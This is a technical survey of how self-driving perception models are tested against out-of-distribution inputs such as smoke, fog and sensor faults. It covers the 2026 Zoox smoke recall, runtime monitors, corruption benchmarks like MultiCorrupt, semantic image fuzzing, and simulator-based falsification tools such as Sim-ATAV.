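# Simulation-based testing of driving perception against out-of-distribution inputs: the tools compared

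## Out-of-distribution inputs and the ways to test perception against them

Self-driving cars rely on machine-learning models to work out what is around them from camera images, laser scans and radar. The models learn from examples and may fail on inputs unlike those examples, such as an image of a smoke-filled road or one taken through a wet lens. Engineers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD). Dangerous ones are hard to collect on public roads, so researchers create them by altering recorded images or by driving a simulated car through altered scenes. They then look for the alterations that lead to a crash.

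In July 2026, Amazon's self-driving car company, Zoox, recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles, as Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters in *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*. Zoox described the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On 20 June, an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene on a road that had not been closed off with cones. The vehicle drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator then guided it out in reverse. Zoox found no injuries or similar events, and it had updated the software on the affected vehicles by 15 July.

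The week before Zoox announced the recall, NHTSA's administrator listed smoke, flares and traffic cones among the things that driverless cars had failed to recognise, in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. NHTSA's letter to developers added that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". This is surely right, but an event can be common on the road and still be scarce in a model's training data. It is not public whether Zoox's training data contained heavy smoke. The company described its update as an enhancement of an "existing capability", so the software already had some means of detecting smoke. The recall therefore documents a failure to detect and respond, but does not establish whether the input was out-of-distribution.

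### What a perception model does

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an autonomous system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Sensors record the surroundings. In the understanding stage, perception models turn the recording into data the rest of the software can use, typically a list of objects, each with a position, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. A planner then predicts what those objects will do and chooses a course, which low-level controllers carry out. If the perception model leaves a pedestrian off the list, the planner chooses a course without accounting for that person.

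Nobody can specify in pixel values what a pedestrian looks like, so the model has to learn it from labelled images. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give this missing specification as one reason conventional safety engineering struggles with perception. They add that a neural network can be wrong with high confidence, so checking for low confidence scores does not reliably catch its errors.

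The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) comes from statistics, where training data is treated as a sample from a probability distribution, in this case over sensor readings and their correct labels. An input is OOD if that distribution gives it almost no probability. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, write the condition as P(x, y) ≈ 0, where x is the sensor reading, y is its label and P is the distribution observed in the training data. By this definition, fog is OOD for a model trained only on clear days, until engineers add foggy images to the training set. Schmidt and colleagues prefer this definition to hand-compiled lists of difficult scenes. They note that one such list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the BMW and Daimler automated systems that drive without constant supervision work only in traffic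 jams.

Inputs outside the training data also differ from inputs outside the car's operational design domain, the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the car. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. Its design domain excludes Chinese signs but includes a European sign that appears in only a handful of training images. The manufacturer is responsible for that European sign, even though the model may never have learned it.

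### Five types of input

*SiMOOD* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) sorts OOD images into the five types below. The last column gives a coarser division common in machine learning. Under covariate shift, an input looks different from the training data, but its correct label is still one of the model's labels. Under semantic shift, the input contains something the model has no label for.

| Type | What differs from the training data | Driving example | Shift |
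|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random variation in pixel values | A grainy camera image in poor light | Covariate |
| Distributional shift | Familiar things appear under unfamiliar conditions | A model trained on daytime images drives at night | Covariate |
| Novelty | An object or class is absent from the training data | A dog crosses the road, and the model has no class for dogs | Semantic |
| Sensor anomaly | The sensor or its lens has a fault | Dead pixels, or condensation on the lens | Covariate |
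| Adversarial input | Someone has optimised the input to make the model err | Black lines painted on the road pass for lane markings | Covariate |

Covariate shift changes p(x), the distribution of the inputs, but not p(y|x), the relation between an input and its correct label. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) includes adversarial inputs in this category, even though these involve an attacker, along with changes of domain and visual style. Four of the five types therefore fall into one category, which is too coarse for engineering purposes, since a backup camera, for example, helps against dead pixels but not against nightfall.

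The five categories also overlap. Ferreira and colleagues' 2024 survey lists random noise among the symptoms of a failing sensor, which would merge two rows of the table. The right row for smoke depends on what the model has to report. When smoke obscures familiar cars and pedestrians, it is a distributional shift, much like fog. But Zoox's software had to detect the smoke itself and respond to it, and a thick plume would be a novelty for a model with no class for smoke.

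An input can also shift in both ways at once. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats covariate and semantic shift as independent axes, so an unknown animal in fog has shifted along both. Schmidt and colleagues built test data for this combination by adding fog to Lost and Found, a collection of road images with unexpected obstacles.

The terms "semantic shift" and "anomaly" have different meanings in different papers. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* ties semantic shift to new categories, whereas the survey by Ferreira and colleagues uses it for known categories that look unusual, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter clothing when the detector was trained in summer. "Anomaly" is more confusing, because Schmidt and colleagues use it for unknown objects and for known objects in odd places, while *SiMOOD*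 uses it for a fault in the image sensor, citing a semiconductor company's paper on sensor safety. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) distinguishes the two meanings as "sensory" and "semantic" anomalies. Calling a sensor fault a "sensor anomaly" avoids the confusion.

### Input, error and hazard

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model can fail on familiar inputs and work on unfamiliar ones. The paper is about runtime monitors, which are programs that observe a neural network in operation and reject inputs they classify as unsafe. Researchers commonly evaluate monitors by how well they detect OOD inputs. The paper proposes evaluating them by how well they detect the network's errors, and shows that the two evaluations can give different results.

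One study defines the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct, meaning f(x) = Ω(x), where Ω(x) is the true answer. This set only partly overlaps with the set of in-distribution inputs. A model that generalises can be correct on some unfamiliar inputs, and a monitor that rejects them makes the system less available without making it safer. The model can also be wrong on inputs that resemble its training data, and a monitor that checks only for unfamiliarity accepts these. For example, a ResNet-34 in the study misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images on which it had been trained.

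The boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs is also hard to draw. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test images step by step, the network's accuracy had fallen by about 13% at the second step, but it still classified more than 80% of the images correctly. Whether those images count as OOD depends on a threshold that is somewhat arbitrary. Novelty is clearer, since a class is either in the model's set of classes or not.

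To measure the gap, the researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD image and accepts every other. They could do this because they knew which images were OOD. They paired each of three standard collections of small images (CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and SVHN) with nine OOD sets: three of novel classes, three of images altered by brightness, blur or pixelation, and three of adversarial attacks. With two network architectures, this gave 54 scenarios. In each, they measured the share of the network's errors that the perfect detector would catch.

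For novel classes, the median share of errors caught was below 0.93, so in most of these scenarios even a perfect OOD detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. The result was worse for altered images and adversarial attacks, where the detector also rejected a sizeable proportion of images that the network had classified correctly. This cannot happen with novel classes, because the network has no correct answer to give. Comparisons between real monitors also depended on whether the task was to catch errors or OOD images. Of the six monitors tested, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting OOD images.

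The figure of 0.93 should not be carried over to cars, because it comes from classifiers of small images and the share of errors caught depends on the mix of data. Every novel image counts as an error and the perfect detector catches all of them, so it misses only the network's errors on familiar images. With equal numbers of familiar and novel images, a share of 0.93 corresponds to a network that gets about 7.5% of the familiar ones wrong. A more accurate network, or a test with more novel images, would give a higher share. The limitation still applies to cars, since even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs will not reveal errors on familiar ones.

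Driving adds another step, from error to hazard. A hazard is a dangerous outcome for the whole vehicle, such as a collision or leaving the lane, and most perception errors do not cause one. A detector may miss a pedestrian who is walking away on the far pavement, or lose one for a tenth of a second, and the car still drives on safely. Hazards can also occur without a perception error. Schmidt and colleagues mention a pedestrian who jumps out from behind a car. The scene is familiar and the model may recognise the person as soon as any part of them is visible, but the car has little time to react. The remedy is to drive slowly past parked cars.

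### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

A test's ability to reveal hazards, and not only errors, depends mainly on whether the car's actions affect what happens next. In an open-loop test, engineers feed the model a fixed sequence of inputs, such as an hour of recorded driving with artificial fog added, and compare each output with the correct answer. The model's output does not affect the next image. Such tests are cheap, can use real sensor data, and yield error rates.

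In a closed-loop test, the software drives the simulated car. A simulator renders an image, the perception model processes it, the planner reacts, simulated physics moves the car, and the simulator renders the next image from the new position. A late detection leaves the car closer to the obstacle and moving faster than a timely one would, and the obstacle fills more of the next frame. The error may grow into a collision or correct itself. Replaying Zoox's recording from 20 June could show whether new software detects the smoke sooner, but not where the car would then have gone, because the recorded images come from the path the car took under the old software.

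*SiMOOD* (Ferreira et al.) argues that measuring performance on a data set is not enough to test a monitor in a perception system. It acknowledges that when engineers test in simulation instead, the time needed to generate varied tests grows quickly as the possible combinations multiply. Closed-loop testing also depends on rendered images, which differ from those of a real camera.

Both kinds of test need an oracle, the rule that decides whether the system passed. In an open-loop test, the oracle is usually the correct label for each frame, but that label may no longer be fair if the engineers have altered the image. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a heavily corrupted picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. Similarly, when artificial smoke completely covers a pedestrian, the label still includes the pedestrian, but no model could find one from that image. A closed-loop oracle avoids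 part of this problem because it is based on what the vehicle does, such as whether it hits something, and a careful driver who cannot see through smoke is expected to slow down.

A safety margin shows how close the car came to failing, which a plain pass or fail does not. It is a number computed from the run, positive as long as the car is safe and zero or negative once the hazard occurs. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes a simple margin for an industrial robot that must not collide with people. It compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that its laser detects. This comparison is harder to make on a car in operation, because a laser alone cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and the two call for different responses. A simulator largely removes this difficulty because it keeps the exact position of every object, so engineers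 can compute the margin without relying on the perception model they are testing.

### The smallest change that causes a hazard

Finding some input that makes a car crash is easy, since blacking out the camera will usually do it. It is more informative to find the smallest change that suffices. Written as a search problem:

minimise d(δ) subject to ρ(δ) ≤ 0

Here δ is a perturbation, a controlled change to an image, a scene or the output of the perception model. Its size is d(δ), and ρ(δ) is the safety margin of the run with that perturbation. Only perturbations that cause the hazard satisfy ρ(δ) ≤ 0, and a solution is a minimal perturbation. The problem is interesting only if the car is safe without a perturbation, so that ρ(0) > 0.

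The size of the smallest change that makes perception fail matters in practice. Failing in light haze is a more serious problem than failing only in smoke thick enough to blind a human driver. However, researchers disagree about how to measure d, and the smallest change by one measure may not be the smallest by another.

Solving the problem mostly takes trial and error, because ρ has no formula in a full driving simulation and each value requires a run. Any failing perturbation the search finds gives an upper bound on the true minimum. Showing that no smaller perturbation fails would require trying them all or proving it mathematically. If the margin only ever falls as a perturbation grows, engineers can raise the intensity until the car fails, but the margin may not behave this way when several perturbations act together.

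An invented example shows the parts at work. A car travels at 12 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, 144/12, or 12 m. A pedestrian stands in its lane, and the perception model could first detect them at 20 m. If it does, and the car brakes at once, the car stops with 8 m to spare. The camera delivers ten frames per second, so each frame in which the model misses the pedestrian costs 1.2 m. Let the perturbation be a run of n missed frames, starting at 20 m, and let its size be n. The safety margin is then

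ρ(n) = 20 − 12 − 1.2n = 8 − 1.2n

With six missed frames, the margin is 0.8 m and the car stops just short of the pedestrian. A seventh reduces the margin to −0.4 m and the car reaches the pedestrian at a little over 2 m/s, so the minimal perturbation is seven missed frames. If the perturbation were smoke of density d, the minimal perturbation would be the thinnest smoke that hides the pedestrian from the model for those seven frames.

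Now suppose the model detects the pedestrian in the first frame but misses them in the next seven, and the planner brakes at the first detection and keeps braking. The car stops with the full 8 m to spare. An open-loop test would score both cases the same because each has seven misses.

The answer depends on the car's speed as well as the perception model. At 14 m/s, the same car needs 16.3 m to stop and travels 1.4 m per frame. With the same detector and pedestrian, it stops about 0.9 m from the pedestrian if the detector misses two frames, and a third missed frame causes a collision.

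## Editing recorded driving data: semantic image fuzzing and corruption benchmarks

Editing recorded driving data is an easy way to create unfamiliar inputs. Engineers alter an image or laser scan that people have already labelled, then compare the perception model's output with the correct answer. The original labels still apply if the edit changes only how the scene looks, as added fog does, but the correct answer changes if the edit changes what is in the scene. All these tests are open-loop, meaning that the model's output does not affect later inputs.

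### Semantic image fuzzing

Fuzzing is a way of testing software by running it on large numbers of randomly altered inputs. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, applied the idea to perception by altering the objects in street photographs. Their tool, semImFuzz, uses Cityscapes, a data set of street scenes in which people have assigned a class such as "road" or "car" to the pixels of each image. A test case is a pair (S, I), where S is the image and I is the correct class map. Each edit has two coordinated parts, m_S for the image and m_I for the class map. A model P passes the edited test if

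P(m_S(S)) ≈ m_I(I)

When the tool pastes a car into the image, it also relabels the pixels the car covers as "car", so nobody has to label the new image by hand.

To add a car, the tool picks a photograph that contains a road, then takes a car from another photograph. The car must be unobstructed and at least 100 pixels long or high. The tool pastes it at the same pixel position it had in its original photograph, which keeps its size and angle plausible if the two scenes have similar perspective. Before pasting, the tool checks that the vanishing points of the two photographs lie in the same quadrant, that the lower left corner of the car falls on the road, and that the car's median brightness is within about 2% of that of the area it will cover. If a check fails, the tool tries another car. It adds pedestrians in the same way, with a minimum size of 50 pixels. It can also recolour a car,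 which leaves the class map unchanged.

Removing an object was harder, and Woodlief and colleagues left it out of their experiment. Their prototype filled the gap with generated pixels, but the image was distorted where the car had been, and the correct labels for the filled area were unknown.

Some unrealistic images pass the checks. The tool draws no shadows, and it sometimes pastes a car over a pedestrian or at the wrong scale. Woodlief and colleagues trained a classifier on more than 48,000 images to reject such images. It learned to tell edited images from originals but not realistic edits from unrealistic ones, so they had to judge realism by eye.

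### What 150,000 edited images revealed

The researchers tested the five highest-ranked systems on the Cityscapes leaderboard that had public code and trained models. They discarded 42 of the data set's 3,475 images because the best of the five systems already performed poorly on them. The tool generated 150,000 tests from the remaining images, 50,000 each with an added car, an added person or a recoloured car. The researchers then measured how far each system's percentage of correctly labelled pixels fell between the original image and the edited one. They ignored drops of less than one percentage point, which ordinary errors at the edges of objects can produce, and called larger drops inconsistencies.

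They found 1,210 inconsistencies in 884 images, about 0.6% of the total. Added cars accounted for 877, added people for 280 and recolouring for 53. In one image, an added person hid part of a bus, and a system called EfficientPS relabelled the bus as a train, a drop of 1.4 points. In another, an added car hid part of a truck, and EfficientPS labelled some of the truck as a building. This caused a drop of 23.3 points, equivalent to over five times the area of the test car's bonnet, which is visible at the bottom of every Cityscapes image.

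A high benchmark score is a poor guide to how a system copes with these edits. The two systems with the best leaderboard scores, EfficientPS and NVIDIA's system, had the most inconsistencies, with 477 and 211 respectively. Unrealistic images inflate these counts. The three researchers inspected every image that caused a drop of five points or more, and a tenth of those that caused smaller drops, and rejected an image if any of them found it unrealistic. For EfficientPS, they rejected 43% of the images with the smallest drops and 53% of those with the largest. Even if half of its inconsistencies were spurious, EfficientPS would still have more than any other system's uncorrected count.

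It is less clear why the systems failed. The added object may create a difficult but plausible scene, or the model may react to traces of the pasting, such as a missing shadow. Woodlief and colleagues point out that recolouring a car changes as many pixels as adding that car elsewhere, yet causes few failures, so the size of the edit alone does not explain the failures. But recolouring leaves the car's outline and shadow intact, so this comparison does not rule out traces of pasting as the cause.

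The method is much faster than labelling new photographs by hand. Adding an object takes about 0.6 seconds and recolouring a car about 0.1 seconds, whereas labelling a street image by hand to the Cityscapes standard takes more than 90 minutes on average. At those rates, a computer generates all 150,000 tests in about 19 hours, while people would need at least 225,000 hours to label as many new photographs. The comparison excludes the original labels, which took over 5,000 hours at the same rate, and the few seconds a person needs to judge whether a suspicious image is realistic.

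The tool can paste only objects that the data set contains and labels. Woodlief and colleagues wanted to add crashed vehicles, for example, but Cityscapes has no label for them. Every pasted object belongs to a familiar class, so an edit cannot create a novelty and produces at most a mild distributional shift through an unusual arrangement. The tool also chooses edits at random, without using earlier results to look for failures or for smaller edits that still cause them. The number of serious inconsistencies was still rising when the experiment ended.

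### Corruption benchmarks

A corruption benchmark applies a fixed set of degradations to a standard data set and measures how much accuracy a model loses. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a corruption benchmark for detectors that combine cameras with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light and produces a cloud of 3D points. It applies ten corruptions at three levels of severity to nuScenes, a driving data set recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam LiDAR.

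Each level corresponds to a setting in the program that alters the data. For fog, an existing simulation shortens the LiDAR's range and weakens its returns. *MultiCorrupt* converts the same fog parameters into a haze on the camera images, so both sensors record the same weather. For snow, the program scatters opaque spheres through the scene and models reflections from wet ground.

The benchmark scores each detector with the nuScenes detection score (NDS). This combines mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure that penalises both missed objects and false detections, with errors in properties such as an object's size and orientation. Beemelmanns and colleagues then compute what they call resistance ability:

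RA(c, s) = M(c, s) / M(clean)

M(c, s) is the detector's score under corruption c at severity s, and M(clean) is its score on the original data. Averaging RA over the three severities gives one number per corruption, and averaging those numbers over the ten corruptions gives one number per detector. DeepInteraction, for example, scored 69.1 on clean data and had an RA of 0.583 in fog, so its average score in fog was about 40.

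The table gives the mildest and harshest settings and the range of resistance across the five detectors tested. The last column classifies each entry by the five types of OOD input.

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 3 | Resistance, lowest to highest | OOD type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Light image noise | Heavy image noise | 0.929–0.988 | Noise |
| Motion blur | Jitter of 0.06 | Jitter of 0.13 | 0.826–0.866 | Noise |
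| Brightness | +0.5 | +0.7 | 0.937–0.993 | Distributional shift |
| Fog | 300 m visibility | 50 m visibility | 0.583–0.806 | Distributional shift |
| Snow | 5 mm/h | 70 mm/h | 0.748–0.833 | Distributional shift |
| Missing camera frames | 20% chance | 60% chance | 0.842–0.985 | Sensor anomaly |
| Missing LiDAR points | 70% of points | 90% of points | 0.851–0.925 | Sensor anomaly |
| Fewer LiDAR beams | 16 left | 4 left | 0.633–0.786 | Sensor anomaly |
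| Sensors misaligned in space | 1°, 20% chance | 3°, 60% chance | 0.685–0.809 | Sensor anomaly |
| Sensors misaligned in time | 20% frozen frames | 60% frozen frames | 0.742–0.788 | Sensor anomaly |

The detector CMT did best overall, with a mean resistance of 0.865, and DeepInteraction did worst, with 0.795. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how each design combines sensor data. DeepInteraction mixes camera and LiDAR data early, so a fault in either spreads to the whole system. CMT keeps the two more separate, and its developers trained it with one sensor's data randomly missing.

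LiDAR faults appear to do more damage than camera faults. Removing beams lowered every detector's score by at least a fifth, while brightening or darkening the images lowered none by more than about 7%. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern. However, the comparison depends on the chosen settings. Cutting a LiDAR from 32 beams to four is a drastic fault, and there is no evidence that it is equivalent to adding 0.7 to the brightness of an image.

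### Larger sets and recent results

*Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, describes a larger collection of 27 corruptions, 3D-Corruptions-AD. In 2023, Dong and colleagues applied them to three driving data sets, KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo, to produce KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. The corruptions cover weather, sensor faults, motion, misalignment and distorted objects, each at five levels. *RoboFusion* (2024) notes that Dong and colleagues altered only the validation data. A model trained on the clean training data is therefore tested on corruptions that were absent from its training.

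*Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on nuScenes-C, averaged over the five levels. The mAP of BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, fell from 41.7 on clean data to 5.7 in artificial snow. CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR, fell from 59.3 to 55.9 in snow, but to 11.0 when the corruption disturbed the correction of the laser scan for the car's own movement. The paper's own detector, RoboDistill, which uses both sensors, fell from 70.5 to 69.0 in snow, but to 47.3 when the LiDAR lost part of its field of view.

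RoboDistill's results need a large caveat, because Song and colleagues had pretrained its image model on all the corruption types in the benchmark, so the test corruptions were not OOD for that part of the detector. On KITTI-C's artificial rain, the detector scored 86.8 with this pretraining and 56.8 with a general-purpose image model. Some of that gain may come from the clean driving images also used in the pretraining. The result shows that engineers can prepare a detector for known corruptions, but it gives little indication of how the detector would handle unexpected ones.

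*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolbox that converts ordinary driving data into a benchmark of natural distribution shifts. Li and colleagues used it to create nuScenes-N, which has 11 shifts in three groups: weather and sunlight, sensor noise, and changes to objects, such as stretching or rotation. They tested two camera-only detectors. The mAP of one, FCOS3D, fell from 29.8 on clean images to 18.0 in fog, 3.6 with Gaussian noise and 2.07 in snow, but only to 27.3 in strong sunlight. The toolbox can apply shifts at five strengths, but Li and colleagues set the strength of each shift at random, so these figures do not show how accuracy changes as a shift grows stronger.

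Much smaller changes can also affect detection. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, studied normal LiDAR sensor noise. Their framework, SORBET, moves points in KITTI's laser scans by less than 2 cm, which is within the stated accuracy of the recordings. This changed the number of obstacles detected by up to 17.5% for PointRCNN, the most sensitive of five detectors. Repeated runs of PointRCNN on identical data differed by only four to seven obstacles out of about 13,000, so chance does not explain the result. The same shifts changed the count for TED, the newest detector, by at most about 3%. The largest effect, 23.5%, came from removing 60% of the points on each obstacle to imitate a darker surface that reflects less laser light.

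Data corrupted with artificial weather may also differ from what sensors record in real weather. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes DENSE, a data set recorded over more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe, with real fog that limits visibility to 20–100 m. Only *MultiCorrupt*'s harshest fog falls within that range. Real recordings avoid errors in simulating fog, but engineers cannot adjust the fog's density while keeping the rest of the scene the same.

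### Unusual objects and OOD detectors

None of these corruptions introduces a new kind of object. A stretched car, for example, is still labeled as a car. To test perception on new kinds of objects with recorded data, engineers can use photographs of real unusual objects. Li and colleagues describe one such data set, CODA, as a realistic and diverse collection of difficult cases for object detectors. Their examples include a novel object, a familiar object in an abnormal state, fog, rain, motion blur and overexposure. Lost and Found, which contains unexpected road obstacles, serves a similar purpose.

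These photographs contain real lighting, shadows and textures, which pasted objects often lack. But such cases are hard to collect and expensive to label, which is why Li and colleagues built a toolbox for artificial shifts. A photograph also shows an object at only one distance and angle. If a detector misses a fallen ladder 40 m away, the photograph can't be used to test whether it would have found the ladder at 30 m, in time to brake.

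Altered images are also used to test OOD detectors. A benchmark presented in April 2026 compared nine detectors on real and simulated driving images, using three weather effects and four adversarial attacks to create the OOD inputs. Detectors that measure the distance between an image's internal features and those of the training images performed best, closely followed by those that estimate how probable the features are. Detectors that reconstruct the image or rely on generative adversarial networks were less consistent. The benchmark covers distributional shift and adversarial inputs, but not novelty or sensor anomalies. Its scores measure how well a detector recognises altered images rather than how well it catches the perception model's errors.

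### An accuracy curve without a hazard

If researchers report results for each severity level separately, a corruption benchmark yields a curve of accuracy against severity. The curve can show whether a detector degrades gradually or collapses at a certain point, which is lost when the results are averaged. But even the full curve doesn't measure whether detection errors lead to danger on the road, because no car acts on the detections. Li and colleagues tested driving separately in a simulator, with dangerous traffic situations instead of their image corruptions.

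Accuracy over a whole data set also hides the errors that matter most for a moving car. In the invented pedestrian example, the seven missed frames that caused the collision last 0.7 seconds. The nuScenes data set is labelled every half second, so the benchmark would include only one or two labelled frames from that time and average them with about 6,000 others.

These benchmarks cannot identify a minimal perturbation either, because they have no safety margin. Engineers could substitute a threshold, such as the point at which a detector loses a fifth of its score, but the benchmarks' fixed levels would locate it only roughly. If a detector passes at *MultiCorrupt*'s second fog level and fails at its third, the threshold lies between 150 m and 50 m of visibility. To narrow the range, engineers would have to generate and test fog of intermediate density.

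Comparing different corruptions is even harder. Song and colleagues note that the levels in KITTI-C and nuScenes-C are not calibrated to physical quantities such as visibility or snowfall. *MultiCorrupt* specifies fog by visibility in metres and misalignment by angle in degrees, but no common scale relates the two. If a detector fails at level 2 for fog and level 3 for misalignment, the fog is not necessarily the smaller change.

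## Searching scene parameters in a simulator: Sim-ATAV and VerifAI

In a driving simulator, the car acts on what its perception system detects, and engineers can change the scene instead of a finished image. They describe the scene by parameters, such as the colour of a parked car or the speed of a pedestrian. Each set of values produces one run, and a search program can use the results of earlier runs to choose the next set. The search succeeds when it finds a run in which the car violates a safety requirement. Researchers call this falsification because one such run disproves the claim that the car always meets the requirement.

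*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) presented Sim-ATAV, a falsification tool that runs in the robot simulator Webots. A neural network, SqueezeDet, detects cars and pedestrians in images from a simulated front camera. A simple controller brakes fully when it predicts a collision, and also steers away if little time remains. The researchers started with a version of SqueezeDet trained on real street images from KITTI, then trained it further on images from the simulator.

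### Turning a requirement into a number

Sim-ATAV guides its search by computing a safety margin, called robustness, for each run. It computes the margin from a requirement written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Engineers write these requirements by joining comparisons, such as "the distance to the pedestrian exceeds zero", with operators such as "and", "always" and "eventually".

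| Part of the requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| The distance exceeds c | The distance minus c |
| Not A | The robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The lower of the two values |
| A or B | The higher of the two values |
| Always A | The lowest value of A over the stated period |
| Eventually A | The highest value of A over the stated period |

For the requirement "never come within ε of any object", these rules give

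ρ = min over objects i and times t of (distance to i at time t − ε)

Suppose ε is zero, and the car passes a parked van with 0.9 m to spare and later stops 0.4 m short of a pedestrian. The robustness is 0.4. If a faster pedestrian reduces the gap to 0.1 m, the robustness falls to 0.1. Both runs are safe, but the search can use the lower robustness as evidence that a faster pedestrian brings the car closer to a collision.

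STL can also express requirements on perception, because the simulator provides every object's true position. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) adds LiDAR and radar to Sim-ATAV and defines several such requirements. One requires a sensor to detect any object visible to it within a fixed time. Another forbids a collision shortly after a period in which a sensor missed a visible object or reported its position with a large error. This second requirement directs the search toward perception errors that precede a hazard.

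### Covering arrays, then simulated annealing

The 2018 test takes place on a one-way street with parked cars on both sides. A pedestrian steps out between two of them, crosses in front of the test car, then turns back. Thirteen parameters are discrete: the models and colours of five cars, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, and whether there is fog. Three are continuous: the starting positions of the test car and one parked car, and the pedestrian's speed. Even with four values for each continuous parameter, there are 31.25 billion combinations.

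Sim-ATAV reduces this number with a covering array, a short list of tests that includes every combination of values for any t parameters. Take three choices with two options each: a blue or white car, fog or clear air, and a slow or fast pedestrian. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of values:

- blue car, fog, slow pedestrian
- blue car, clear air, fast pedestrian
- white car, fog, fast pedestrian
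- white car, clear air, slow pedestrian

For the street scene, 47 tests covered all 2,562 pairs of values. Combinations matter because a detector's errors may depend on several features together. In an example from the 2019 paper, the detector missed a white car next to a pedestrian in white trousers. With another model of white car, it detected the car but missed the pedestrian. Tests that cover only pairs can still miss a failure that requires three particular values.

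The second stage keeps the discrete choices from the most promising test and varies the continuous parameters by simulated annealing. This method makes a random change and keeps it if the result improves. To help escape dead ends, it also keeps some changes that make the result worse, but does so less often as the search goes on. After at most 50 runs, Sim-ATAV moves on to the next most promising test.

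### What Sim-ATAV found

Crashes were easy to find in the 2018 scene because the controller was simple. Tuncali and colleagues therefore looked for "glancing" cases, in which the car barely hits or barely misses something. The search minimised |ρ|, the distance of the robustness from zero. Such cases are useful to designers because a small improvement would often have prevented a collision at very low speed.

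The researchers compared three methods over 20 trials of 200 runs each. The first chose every parameter at random. The second ran the 47 covering-array tests and then chose the continuous parameters at random. The full method ran the same 47 tests and then used annealing for the remaining 153 runs. On average, the full method came closest to zero robustness and the purely random method stayed furthest away. The experiment supports this ranking, but it used one scene and one controller, and the researchers presented the results as fitted curves, so it gives little evidence of how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

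In one covering-array test, SqueezeDet failed to detect a white car ahead, but the test car steered around it. Annealing then kept the same colours and models, changed the continuous parameters, and found a run in which similar detection failures led to a rear-end collision.

In 2019, the researchers simulated a pedestrian stepping out in front of a car travelling at 10–30 m/s. They ran 195 covering-array tests, then up to 300 annealing runs for each requirement, starting from tests that the car had passed. Each run took about 40 seconds.

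| Requirement | Failures in the covering array | Further failures from annealing |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 67 | 5 |
| Timely detection of visible objects | 65 | 8 |
| No collision soon after a perception error | 67 | 12 |

Annealing found few further failures. Starting from passed tests made failures harder to find, but without a random search for comparison, these figures do not show that annealing did better than chance.

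Because both counts are 67, and a run can break the rule about collisions after perception errors only if it contains a collision, every collision in the covering array must have followed such an error. The errors may not have caused the collisions, however. Tuncali and colleagues set up the scene so that the car was 1.4 seconds from the pedestrian when the pedestrian was directly in front of it. At 30 m/s, that is 42 m, but a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 56 m to stop, so a car that began braking only at that moment could not stop in time, however good its detector.

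A test with all three sensors was more clearly related to perception. The test car was turning left at an intersection when an oncoming car ran a red light. After 58 runs, the search found a case in which the test car misjudged the other car's position, predicted no collision, and braked too late. The researchers chose the rule about perception errors for this scene because ordinary collisions were easy to produce and often unavoidable. If a search controls other road users and the only rule is "never collide", it may drive them into the test car.

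### Testing the classifier and the vehicle separately

Sim-ATAV simulates the whole car in every run, even where a perception error could make no difference. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, narrowed the search by analysing the vehicle and the image classifier separately. Their main example was an automatic emergency brake that used radar up to 30 m and a camera with a classifier beyond that. The method has four steps:

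1. Simulate the vehicle with an imaginary classifier that is always right, and record the starting speeds and distances from which it avoids a collision. Call this set U⁺.
2. Repeat with a classifier that is always wrong to get a second set, U⁻.
3. Take the starting conditions that are in U⁺ but not in U⁻. The classifier's answers can decide whether the car crashes only in this "region of uncertainty".
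4. Look for images from this region that the real classifier gets wrong, then run the complete system on them.

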